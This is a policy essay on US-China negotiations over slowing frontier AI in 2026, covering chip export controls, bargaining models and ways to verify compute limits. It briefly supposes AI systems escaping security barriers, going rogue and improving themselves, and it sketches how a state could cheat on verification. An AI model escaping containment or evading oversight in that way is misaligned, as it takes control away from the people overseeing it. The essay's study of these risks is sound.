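In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, described as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, a figure Qi (2026) cites in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, and the leading American laboratories have some that are stronger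 than those they have released.

The gap in compute looks more like that of the 1950s. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That ratio of roughly 14 to 1 is slightly higher than the warhead ratio of 1955, though it compares two sites rather than two countries. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but warns that sources define a data centre differently.

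### Why the chip controls were part of the plan

Amodei hoped that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. A lead of a few months can't pay for that, as a simple model shows. Let G be the American lead in months. Let v be the Americans' speed after slowing down and w the Chinese speed, both as fractions of a common earlier speed, with w greater than v. China draws level after

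T = G / (w − v)

In that time the Americans make only as much progress as they would have made in v × T months at the old speed, so they gain (1 − v) × T months. If China does not slow at all, w is 1 and the extra time is G. In that case, slowing more gently makes the lead last longer but gains no more time in total.

Suppose the lead is three months and the Americans halve their speed.

| Chinese speed | Months until China draws level | Extra months gained |
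|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 3 |
| 75% | 12 | 6 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 |
| 50% or less | Never | No limit |

Gaining a year or two would require cutting Chinese progress to about 60 percent of its former speed, whether through a treaty or a shortage of chips. Amodei therefore saw export controls as a way to slow down safely without China's consent, but Beijing took them to mean that the Americans intended to slow China whether it agreed or not.

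The actual limit may be looser than the one in the model. Anthropic says that Chinese developers are closing the gap through distillation. If so, their progress depends partly on American progress. They would have less to copy once the Americans slowed down, and although copying can bring them close to the leader, it is a poor way to overtake it.

### The Chinese replies

The Global Times, a tabloid belonging to the Communist Party's main newspaper, published its editorial on 14 September. It accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial objected to his proposal but accepted the danger he described, warning that excluding China would increase the risk of humans losing control of AI.

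The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the same day that all parties should jointly promote open and inclusive AI development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance. He was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). He did not reject pacing itself in his published answer. The commerce ministry was harsher. It called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, Stan reports.

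Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down and openly seeking a wider American lead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, said the front-runners were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that even neutral rules might do this. Newcomers often can't afford the testing and audits that established companies can, so the rules would slow the competitors more than the leaders.

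Other analysts based their arguments on Anthropic's behaviour. The company was preparing to raise $100 billion in a share offering that would value it at about $2 trillion, and Amodei published his essay the day after the plan was reported. It had also signed long contracts for compute, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Global Times concluded that a company that truly wanted to slow down would behave differently.

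The share offering proves little, because a company about to sell shares has a motive to make its technology sound powerful but also takes a risk by telling investors that the technology is dangerous and that the company plans to develop it more slowly. Altman had also said, in an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, that OpenAI would not sell shares that year because it had too much safety work to do. Six days later, Global Times still listed preparations for share offerings among the ways "the same companies" were speeding up.

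The compute contracts are better evidence, although Amodei had never promised to stop training models and also needs data centres to serve customers. A company that slows its research while adding chips can speed up again at any time, with more computing power than before. Moscow had similarly complained that the atomic pool did not restrict bomb production.

Qi reported a more sweeping argument from Chinese experts, who told the newspaper that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who opposed any moratorium shared one aim, to contain China. This looks like the bad-faith model, since the experts treated both a slowdown and a refusal to slow down as hostile. But they had some excuse, because people in both camps had said openly that they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

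These are all public statements, several from one newspaper, so they show the official line better than the leadership's thinking. The Chinese press did distinguish between Americans. Drawing on the Guardian, the news site Guancha (观察者网) called Amodei the loudest of the China hawks in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), but noted that Hassabis seldom spoke about China in public and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia supported the use of Chinese models.

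### Objections from Americans

On 14 September, President Donald Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the next day that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and had tied the slowdown to the American lead to avoid this. Beijing, however, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back.

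Other Americans suspected the same commercial motives as the Chinese analysts. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought it would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing its own share offering. Shultz welcomed the embedded evaluators but thought Amodei was begging for an AI Cold War.

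These critics help in judging the Chinese reaction because they were not citizens of a rival state. Several had interests of their own, and the Global Times quoted those who supported its argument. But when Americans and Chinese raise the same objection to the same text, reactive devaluation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Part of the argument about sincerity also confuses whether Anthropic takes the dangers of AI seriously with whether the United States would exploit a Chinese slowdown. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that it takes the dangers seriously. According to Parekh, the evaluators can publish findings without the company's editorial control, subject to limited redactions, and a company with a great deal to hide would have much to lose from that. Amodei reported by November that the work had begun. But the Chinese government needs to know what the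 United States would do if China slowed down, and it can't learn that from the evaluators' presence in San Francisco. Amodei has said he wants China to remain behind, and he could want that while being entirely sincere about safety.

### Would equal slowing freeze the gap?

An equal slowdown would lengthen a trailing country's delay even if the gap in capability stayed the same. If China is three months behind at present speed and both sides halve their speed, China would need six months to reach the current American level. The slowdown would also keep China from catching up. If Chinese companies were improving a quarter faster than American ones, they would close a three-month gap in a year, but a common speed limit would preserve the gap for as long as the agreement lasted. Tsarapkin made the same objection to a cutoff in the production of bomb material. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an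 AI Deal With China*, starts from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

The conclusion reverses if the gap would otherwise grow. Amodei's main fear is that AI will speed up AI research. A small lead could then become a large one, since the side with better models and more compute would improve faster and keep widening the gap. A speed limit would prevent that, and a rival three months behind might be glad to stay only three months behind. The Chinese analysts who spoke to the Global Times assumed that China was catching up. If so, equal pacing would have kept it behind. But if Amodei was right about recursive self-improvement and China could not match it, pacing might have been the best offer China was likely to get.

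The choice of what to limit also matters. Parekh reports that Amodei preferred checkpoints based on capability for companies in democracies. For example, a model that could escape common security barriers would need certified safety properties before release. Applied to both countries, a checkpoint would let China catch up while the Americans waited for certification. But if the Chinese developer then had to wait just as long, the original gap would return in full. With a three-month gap and a six-month wait, the American company would pass after six months and the Chinese company, arriving three months later, would pass after nine.

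A limit on models would also not narrow the gap in data centres. American companies could keep building them during the agreement, while export controls made it harder for China to do the same. If the agreement collapsed, the side with more chips would quickly pull ahead. Amodei proposed combining equal pacing with unequal access to chips, which would therefore do more to preserve the American lead than equal pacing alone.

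### What inspection would expose

Amodei wrote that global coordination would have to take the challenges of verification seriously, but he did not present the embedded evaluators as a way to inspect China. Verification would probably still require some kind of access to laboratories and data centres, because a developer can train a model privately and conceal its capabilities.

It is less clear than in 1955 which side would lose more from inspections. American companies keep their best models closed, and their training methods are very valuable to competitors. Amodei himself wanted them to strengthen their security. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so outsiders can already test them thoroughly. Inspecting both countries' laboratories might well reveal more to China than to the United States.

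With data centres, by contrast, how much inspections would expose China depends largely on American export controls. Inspectors who counted chips in China could learn how many had been smuggled in, how well the domestic ones worked and where production was falling short. Washington could use that information to tighten its controls. Without export controls, a list of Chinese chips would be much less useful to the United States.

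In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the controls reduce how much inspection China can safely allow. They may also increase how much Washington would demand, because an American government that expects evasion of its controls will also expect evasion of an agreement.

### The offer and the hostile act

Like the U-2 flights, the chip controls give the leader part of what it wants from an agreement without the rival's consent. But the controls were public and already in force, and their supporters presented them as a condition of cooperation.

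This was defensible, because a country that slows down alone takes a risk, and a lead reduces that risk. Mowshowitz, who supports the three bills, argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Without that lead, Trump's objection would be much harder to answer. Washington might not have considered the proposals without the clauses on China.

The export controls were also the part of the plan most likely to become policy. Trump dismissed the slowdown within two days, while export controls already had support in both parties. A Chinese official could reasonably expect the United States to adopt the hostile part of the plan and ignore the rest. Guancha had also reported that AI companies hired former officials from the Biden and Trump administrations to study geopolitical risks and shape policy. This makes it easier to understand why the commerce ministry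 treated a personal essay as American policy, though it was a mistake to read the essay as the government's view of pacing.

A larger lead may also be less safe than Amodei supposed. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

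### Where the comparison with the 1950s fails

Eisenhower could have carried out his own offers, but Amodei could bind only Anthropic. Even an agreement among all the American companies might have needed government help to comply with competition law. China could not accept his third step, because the government that would have had to offer it had not. The test of how a leader behaves when its rival begins to agree therefore can't be applied to the essay.

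The value of a lead in AI is also uncertain in a way that the value of the nuclear lead was not. A country with ten times as many warheads could do specific things that its rival could not. A three-month lead in AI might matter very little, or it might be decisive if the leader's models could design better ones faster than anyone could copy them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Bauschard replies that drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, and that China has plenty of all of these. The two governments can't agree on what a fair limit would be until they have some idea which of these views is right.

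Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, whereas no government in 1955 gave away its bombs. A government can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to Global Times, a report from the spring of 2026 found that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and users had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible American restrictions on such models. A pacing agreement that covered open models would take away China's main commercial advantage over the closed American ones, and one that left them out would allow dangerous capabilities to spread. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought competition from these models was one reason for Amodei's proposals.

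### The talks between the governments

American and Chinese officials had arranged to discuss the safety of frontier AI that September, regardless of what Amodei wrote. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was to lead the American side. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, advised the two governments to share their fears about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to pace its development. It expected no treaty, and acknowledged that the lack of trust might make the attempt look futile. Bessent had said that the United States must stay ahead of China, and Amodei had cited him to support the claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

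Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington late that month. Afterwards the United States announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In his November essay Amodei applauded the incident hotline. He also noted that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so the administration had taken up part of a plan whose main aim the president had dismissed.

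The incident channel was easy for both sides to accept. It does not limit either side's progress, so it cannot keep the gap between them from changing, and each government presumably decides what to report. The most similar Cold War measure was the 1963 hotline. The channel could help prevent a rogue AI system from causing a crisis between the two countries, but neither government would learn much from using it about whether the other would keep a promise that required sacrifice.

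In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements issued after the talks.

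These announcements still commit the two governments to little. Any government can endorse human control, and neither side had said what it would stop doing. But they show that Beijing was willing to discuss the dangers of AI with a rival government just after Chinese newspapers had denounced that country's most prominent advocate of pacing. The Soviet Union had likewise denounced the atomic pool before joining the atomic agency on less threatening terms.

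### China's own proposals

China made a public offer before Amodei did. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and China suggested basing it in the city. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries.

The Chinese offer also suited the side that made it. The organisation would be based in China and would promote the sharing of technology, of which the United States had more to share. Li listed chip shortages among the obstacles to AI development. Amodei wanted rules that preserved the American lead, while the Chinese proposal pointed towards rules that would shrink it. Open models served the same purpose by winning users abroad for Chinese technology.

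The United States was suspicious before it had seen the terms. Three days before Li spoke, the White House had published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which instructed officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to impose centralised control of AI.

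The action plan suggests that it mattered who made the proposal. Kratsios's statement suggests that this was not decisive, because he objected to global control of AI by anyone, including the UN. If France had proposed an identical organisation, Washington might still have refused, but more politely. Washington also had a substantive reason to refuse, since the country with the most compute has the most to lose from a body in which every member has a say. Baruch's majority had favoured the United States in 1946, but a majority made up of developing countries that used free Chinese models might not.

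Rivalry therefore explains some of the disbelief on both sides, but each government also had sound reasons to dislike what the other wanted. A year after rejecting global governance, the Trump administration agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. These arrangements gave no international body authority over American companies and did not require China to accept second place.

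## What an AI leader could offer that a rival would believe

An agreement to slow frontier AI would limit far more than the incident channel of September 2026 does, and the Chinese government would have to judge it while China was behind in AI.

### Limits that leave room to catch up

Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) opens with a conversation in Beijing. The columnist had remarked that even after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow needed more than ten years of slow work before they could coordinate on nuclear weapons. A counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans who cite Cold War arms control as a model may be reminding Chinese listeners of what happened to the Soviet Union.

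Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse permanent second place. They wrote in an earlier piece for Lawfare that if one country gained unassailable military dominance through AI, coming second could mean annihilation in a war.

A ceiling at the same absolute level for both countries would let China catch up, because the leader would reach it first and have to stop, while China could continue until it drew level. A common speed limit would not give China that chance, because the leader could keep advancing at the same rate.

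The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban new training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would stop both the United States and China from training at a scale they have already reached. The two countries would be the first members of the executive council, and each could make its own checks on the other. China would therefore not face a hostile majority, as Moscow did over the Baruch Plan.

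The terms are less equal than they look, because countries could keep using the models they already have. If nobody may train a better one, the best American models will probably remain the best. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. Both points can be true, because the United States would give up the chance to pull further ahead, while China would give up the chance to train a model as good as the current American ones. Raising the ceiling to the level of the best existing model would be fairer to China, but it would also allow more of the training that the agreement is meant to prevent.

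A pact could also use warning signs in place of a fixed ceiling. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust between the two countries. If both countries must brake as soon as either sees a warning sign, the leader will probably see it first, and the rival will have to stop while it is still behind. If each country brakes only when its own models show the sign, the rival can catch up before it has to stop.

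### Whether a threat spoils the offer

Goldstein and Salib want Washington to back its offer with a threat to throttle China, presumably by restricting its access to chips and other things it needs for AI. A threat and a reassurance can work together, although they seem contradictory, if the rival can escape the threat by accepting the offer.

Let s be the chance that the leader is sincere, G what the rival gains from a deal with a sincere leader, and X what it loses if the leader exploits it. Let H be the harm that throttling would do, q₁ the chance of throttling if the rival refuses and q₂ the chance if it accepts. The rival does better by accepting when

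sG − (1 − s)X + (q₁ − q₂)H > 0

If s = 22 percent, G = 2, X = 1 and H = 1, the left-hand side is −0.34 without a threat, and the rival refuses. If throttling is 90 percent likely after a refusal and 10 percent likely after an acceptance, the threat adds 0.8 and the rival accepts. But if the rival thinks throttling is 70 percent likely even after it accepts, the threat adds only 0.2 and the rival still refuses.

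In 2026 the second case was closer to the truth, because Amodei wanted to keep the existing chip controls during any cooperation. China already knew it would face restrictions if it refused, but it had no reason to think that agreeing would end them.

A threat may also make the leader look less sincere. If the threat lowers s from 22 to 15 percent, the rival still accepts in the first case, because −0.55 plus 0.8 is positive. But the rival then signs an agreement that it expects the leader to break, and has a strong reason to prepare for that in secret.

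The threat may also weaken with use. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities by deepening the dependence that motivates it. If China learns to make what Washington withholds, H shrinks. Throttling is therefore probably a better bargaining tool before Washington has fully used it.

### Chips and shared benefits as rewards

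If the chip export controls are what China most resents, relaxing them is the obvious concession. American critics reply that China would take it and give nothing back. They can cite the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Trump did not seem to have received anything in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and had already won a trade truce in October without offering chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was "literally handing away our advantage".

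*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that China has about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Filling those orders could nearly triple China's known stock, and Washington could not recall the chips afterwards.

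But the sale was a poor test of what a concession can achieve. Washington had not asked China to slow down in exchange. A leader who meant to exploit China might also have sold the chips for the money, so Beijing could learn very little about American intentions from the sale. The Carnegie Endowment adds that China began building its own supply chain long before the controls, and that the Chinese government had signalled it would force customers to keep buying from Huawei. Chips may be a weaker reward, then, than either side suggests.

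A leader could reduce the risk by releasing chips in lots, each conditional on the rival's compliance so far. If Washington divided 2 million chips into ten equal lots and China broke its word after the first, the United States would have lost control of 200,000. Washington could also require China to install the chips in data centres that inspectors visit, so that each delivery gave them a more complete count of China's chips. But China might suspect that American chips contained hidden controls, and very small lots would do little to prove the leader's sincerity.

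*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* instead recommends selling China chips matched in quality to its own, so as to keep a "fixed, favorable compute advantage". This may be sensible trade policy, but China could see from the proposal that the offer is designed to keep the gap from closing.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, by contrast, calls for a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese entities, on the grounds that the United States has lost one industry after another to China in the past 25 years. The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, object that a country can't claim to be winning a race while it hands its competitor the tools to catch up. That is right if the aim is to win. The objection is weaker against a trade in which the competitor accepts limits on how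 it uses the tools, but such a trade works only if someone can enforce those limits.

Sharing the benefits of AI would put less at risk. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe drew on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. He proposed that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI for safety at home, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement, partly by controlling chip exports.

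The plan might work well for countries without frontier AI, as sharing reactors and isotopes did in the 1950s, but it has less to offer China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of American growth. But Chinese companies are only months behind, so the previous generation would be of little use to them. The leader could also withdraw access at any time, so sharing would not protect China if relations worsened. Chips that China owned, or a vote on the rules, would be harder to take back.

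### Opening the leader's own sites first

In 1955 mutual inspection would have exposed the weaker side. An AI leader could reverse this by opening its own data centres and laboratories before asking to see its rival's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a fictional scenario of this kind. In it, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and an American company builds a system that can do nearly all remote work. China fears that the system will rapidly improve itself and threatens war. The two governments then make a mostly one-way agreement in which China checks that American development is slow. The monitors spend most of their time at American sites because China has so little compute.

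One-way inspection makes sense where nearly all the danger is in one country. The rival would also have reason to believe the offer, since a leader planning a secret sprint could hardly invite its rival to watch. Many Americans would not accept it as a permanent arrangement. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a condition of any American pacing. A leader could partly address this objection by opening some of its sites for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and closing them again if the rival did not open some of its own.

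### What inspectors can check today

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many AI agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology. Some would work with existing hardware, while others would need large investments first.

Counting new chips is probably the most practical check. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this tracking technically sufficient today, because nobody can secretly build a factory capable of making frontier chips.

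Finding existing chips is much harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large facilities. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But Scher and colleagues would ban unmonitored groups of more than 16 such chips.

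A rough calculation shows why they chose such a small number. An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful training operations a second. Sixteen would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, while 10,000 would need about three days. A hidden site just too small for satellites to detect could therefore break the agreement within days. To find it, inspectors would need sales records, electricity data, informants and surprise visits.

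The problem grows with time. In a longer version of the draft, Scher and colleagues (2025) estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10^24 operations would need about 4 × 10^22. They would therefore also restrict research, which is harder to inspect and which they admit is controversial to ban.

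Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. Electricity meters provide only weak evidence, because an operator can make hidden work look like permitted work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found this in tests on Nvidia chips.

A stronger method is to repeat parts of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer would regularly save a snapshot of the model and a record of the data it had used. An inspector picks a segment, starts from one snapshot, repeats the training on the recorded data and sees whether the result matches the next snapshot. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

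1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent are false, repeating 60 segments gives a 95 percent chance of detection, however long the whole run was.

However, this method tests only the work a developer has logged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, to give inspectors evidence that doesn't come from the chips themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that inspectors also review the code for large training runs, to catch new methods that a country has developed in secret. A country cheating at a small hidden site would still want to use the big monitored clusters for its main training run, where the review could catch those methods. The review would miss a country that was willing to do everything at the hidden site.

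Finally, governments could send inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs but not change anything. To enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement, for example, they might check whether AI agents were using the largest computing jobs to design better models. This needs no new technology, since the companies already keep most of the records.

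### The danger to trade secrets

An inspector who can read a company's code can also learn how to copy its models. This is the most serious objection to whole-lab inspection, and it applies more to American companies than to the more open Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the risks of their plan. A rival could use the agreement to learn what the leader knows, then withdraw and overtake the leader.

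*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that the secrets are badly protected anyway. Employees change jobs and talk, insiders take bribes, and governments can break into company networks. This argument has some merit, but stealing a few documents is different from having permission to read all of them. Khrushchev had a similar worry about Open Skies.

Verification could instead show compliance while revealing little else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests that the two sides define a narrow set of claims to check, such as the size of a training run, and keep the models, training data and customer information hidden. In China, Dong points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour)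 or its data. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems could inspect the work and report only the result.

Sceptics doubt that these tools would survive an attack by a government. A state that owned the chips might extract their secret keys or use a laser to alter their calculations. Both sides would also have to trust the device doing the checking, and neither is likely to trust one that the other built. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore discuss research on verification that both countries could trust in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They expect the available methods to need more testing.

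For now, verification methods that reveal less tend to be less reliable, and the most reliable one reveals nearly everything. An early agreement would probably have to rely on counting chips and rerunning samples of training runs inside the host's own building. Inspectors would enter laboratories only to settle specific doubts. This approach would catch large violations but might miss small ones.

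### An invented offer, worked through

Suppose the leader has 700 units of compute and the rival 100, a ratio of 7 to 1. The leader proposes that each country halve the rate at which its compute grows. Let g(L) and g(R) be the two annual growth rates before the cut. After t years the ratio is

7 × [(1 + g(L)/2) / (1 + g(R)/2)]^t

Who gains depends on which side was growing faster.

| Annual growth without a deal | Ratio after 3 years, no deal | Ratio after 3 years, growth halved |
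|---|---|---|
| Leader 60%, rival 60% | 7.0 to 1 | 7.0 to 1 |
| Leader 40%, rival 100% | 2.4 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Leader 100%, rival 40% | 20.4 to 1 | 13.7 to 1 |

An equal percentage cut slows any change in the ratio, which hurts a rival that is catching up and helps one that is falling behind. In the second row, the rival would have drawn level after about five and a half years without the deal, but needs almost nine with it. So the two governments may disagree about whether the offer is generous simply because their forecasts differ.

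The negotiators must also agree on a forecast of each country's growth before they can halve it, and each government has a reason to exaggerate its plans. They need an exact count of each side's starting stock too, so the rival would have to begin by revealing how weak it is.

Now suppose the leader proposes ceilings that converge on 1,000 units over six years.

| Year | Leader's ceiling | Rival's ceiling | Ratio | Gap |
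|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 100 | 7 to 1 | 600 |
| 2 | 800 | 400 | 2 to 1 | 400 |
| 4 | 900 | 700 | 1.3 to 1 | 200 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

A rival that can double its compute every year catches up after six years, only slightly later than it would without a deal. A rival that grows by 40 percent a year catches up just before the end of the seventh year, and might never do so without a deal. But the deal only permits the rival to build up to its ceiling. If the leader's export controls cut the rival's growth to 10 percent a year, the rival would have only 177 units in the sixth year, and the promise of equality would be worth very little. The leader would have to relax the controls as the rival's ceiling rose.

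In the early years, when the rival is weakest, it would also have to reveal less than the leader. The leader would be building right up to its ceiling from the first year, so inspectors would have to count its chips precisely. The rival's ceiling that year would be 250 units, so if it had 140, it would need to show only that it had fewer than 250 and could keep the exact number secret. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden sites, but they could accept a less precise count.

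If the leader's compute would otherwise have grown by 40 percent a year, this offer means giving up more than four-fifths of what it would have had by the sixth year. Its companies would lose customers and might have to break contracts for data centres. Some sincere leaders would refuse to give up that much. Suppose that only half of sincere leaders would make the offer, compared with 10 percent of exploitative ones. A rival that had thought there was a 20 percent chance the leader was sincere would raise its estimate to 56 percent after the offer. The equal cut might barely change the rival's estimate, because it suits any leader that is losing ground, whether sincere or exploitative.

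Critics who think the United States needs its lead have a strong reply, which is that a lead also protects against cheating. At the start, a rival with 250 hidden units would have 350 in all, half as many as the leader. In the fourth year, the same hidden stock would give it 950 against the leader's 900. As the ceilings converge, a smaller hidden stock is enough to overtake the leader, and by the sixth year any hidden chips would put the rival ahead.

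The critics also doubt that China would keep its side of the bargain. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department arms control official, rates China's willingness to make and honour robust AI safety commitments as low. A leader who shared that view would be right to reject the plan unless inspection was very good.

One answer is to tie each step to the quality of inspection. The rival's ceiling would rise only once inspectors could find any hidden stock larger than the gap the next step would leave. With today's methods, inspectors might never be confident enough for the last steps, and the ceilings might stop at 900 and 700. China would still be second, though by a much smaller margin. A leader who can't safely promise full equality would do better to say so than to promise it and later find a reason to stop.

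How much of a lead the United States needs is also in dispute. Scher and colleagues estimated in their draft that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *America First* questions whether China could overtake at all, and asks whether the United States might slow down without waiting for an agreement. If it could, slowing down alone would be a tolerable risk and would show China that the Americans meant what they said about the danger. If the six-month estimate is right, a slowdown would be short and risky.

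### How to make the offer

Good terms can still fail if the leader presents them badly. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. The examples in the table adapt these signals to a pacing offer.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to sign a published text |
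| Sunk cost | At once, with no refund | Equipping its own data centres for inspection |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, for as long as the policy lasts | Keeping its compute under a ceiling |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can earn some of it back | Research that makes AI models easier to understand |

Some of these signals give a rival little evidence about whether the leader would exploit it if it slowed down. Research on understanding AI models shows concern for safety, but it has this limit, and a company can recover the expense by selling better products. Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its Claude model, one of the report's corporate examples, has the same limit. An instalment cost is more informative, because a leader waiting to exploit the rival falls further from its goal every year. But the evidence takes time to build up, and the leader can stop bearing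 the cost at any time.

Private talks would screen out a leader who only wants public praise, but not one who hopes the rival will accept terms that damage it, so the offer still needs terms that such a leader would not propose. Secrecy would also cause political trouble in the United States, where Congress and the companies would resent learning late about limits they would have to live with. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that official AI talks are vulnerable to worries about intent, access and relative advantage, all of which a public quarrel would make worse.

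A third party, such as a smaller country or a group of scientists, could put the text forward, which should reduce the reactive devaluation that the 1986 survey on nuclear cuts found. A UN brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), already covers technical and institutional ways to check what developers do. Washington has rejected international control of AI, so the sponsor would probably have to propose terms without enforcing them. Sponsorship would not improve bad terms, and Beijing would trust the text less if it discovered that American officials had written it.

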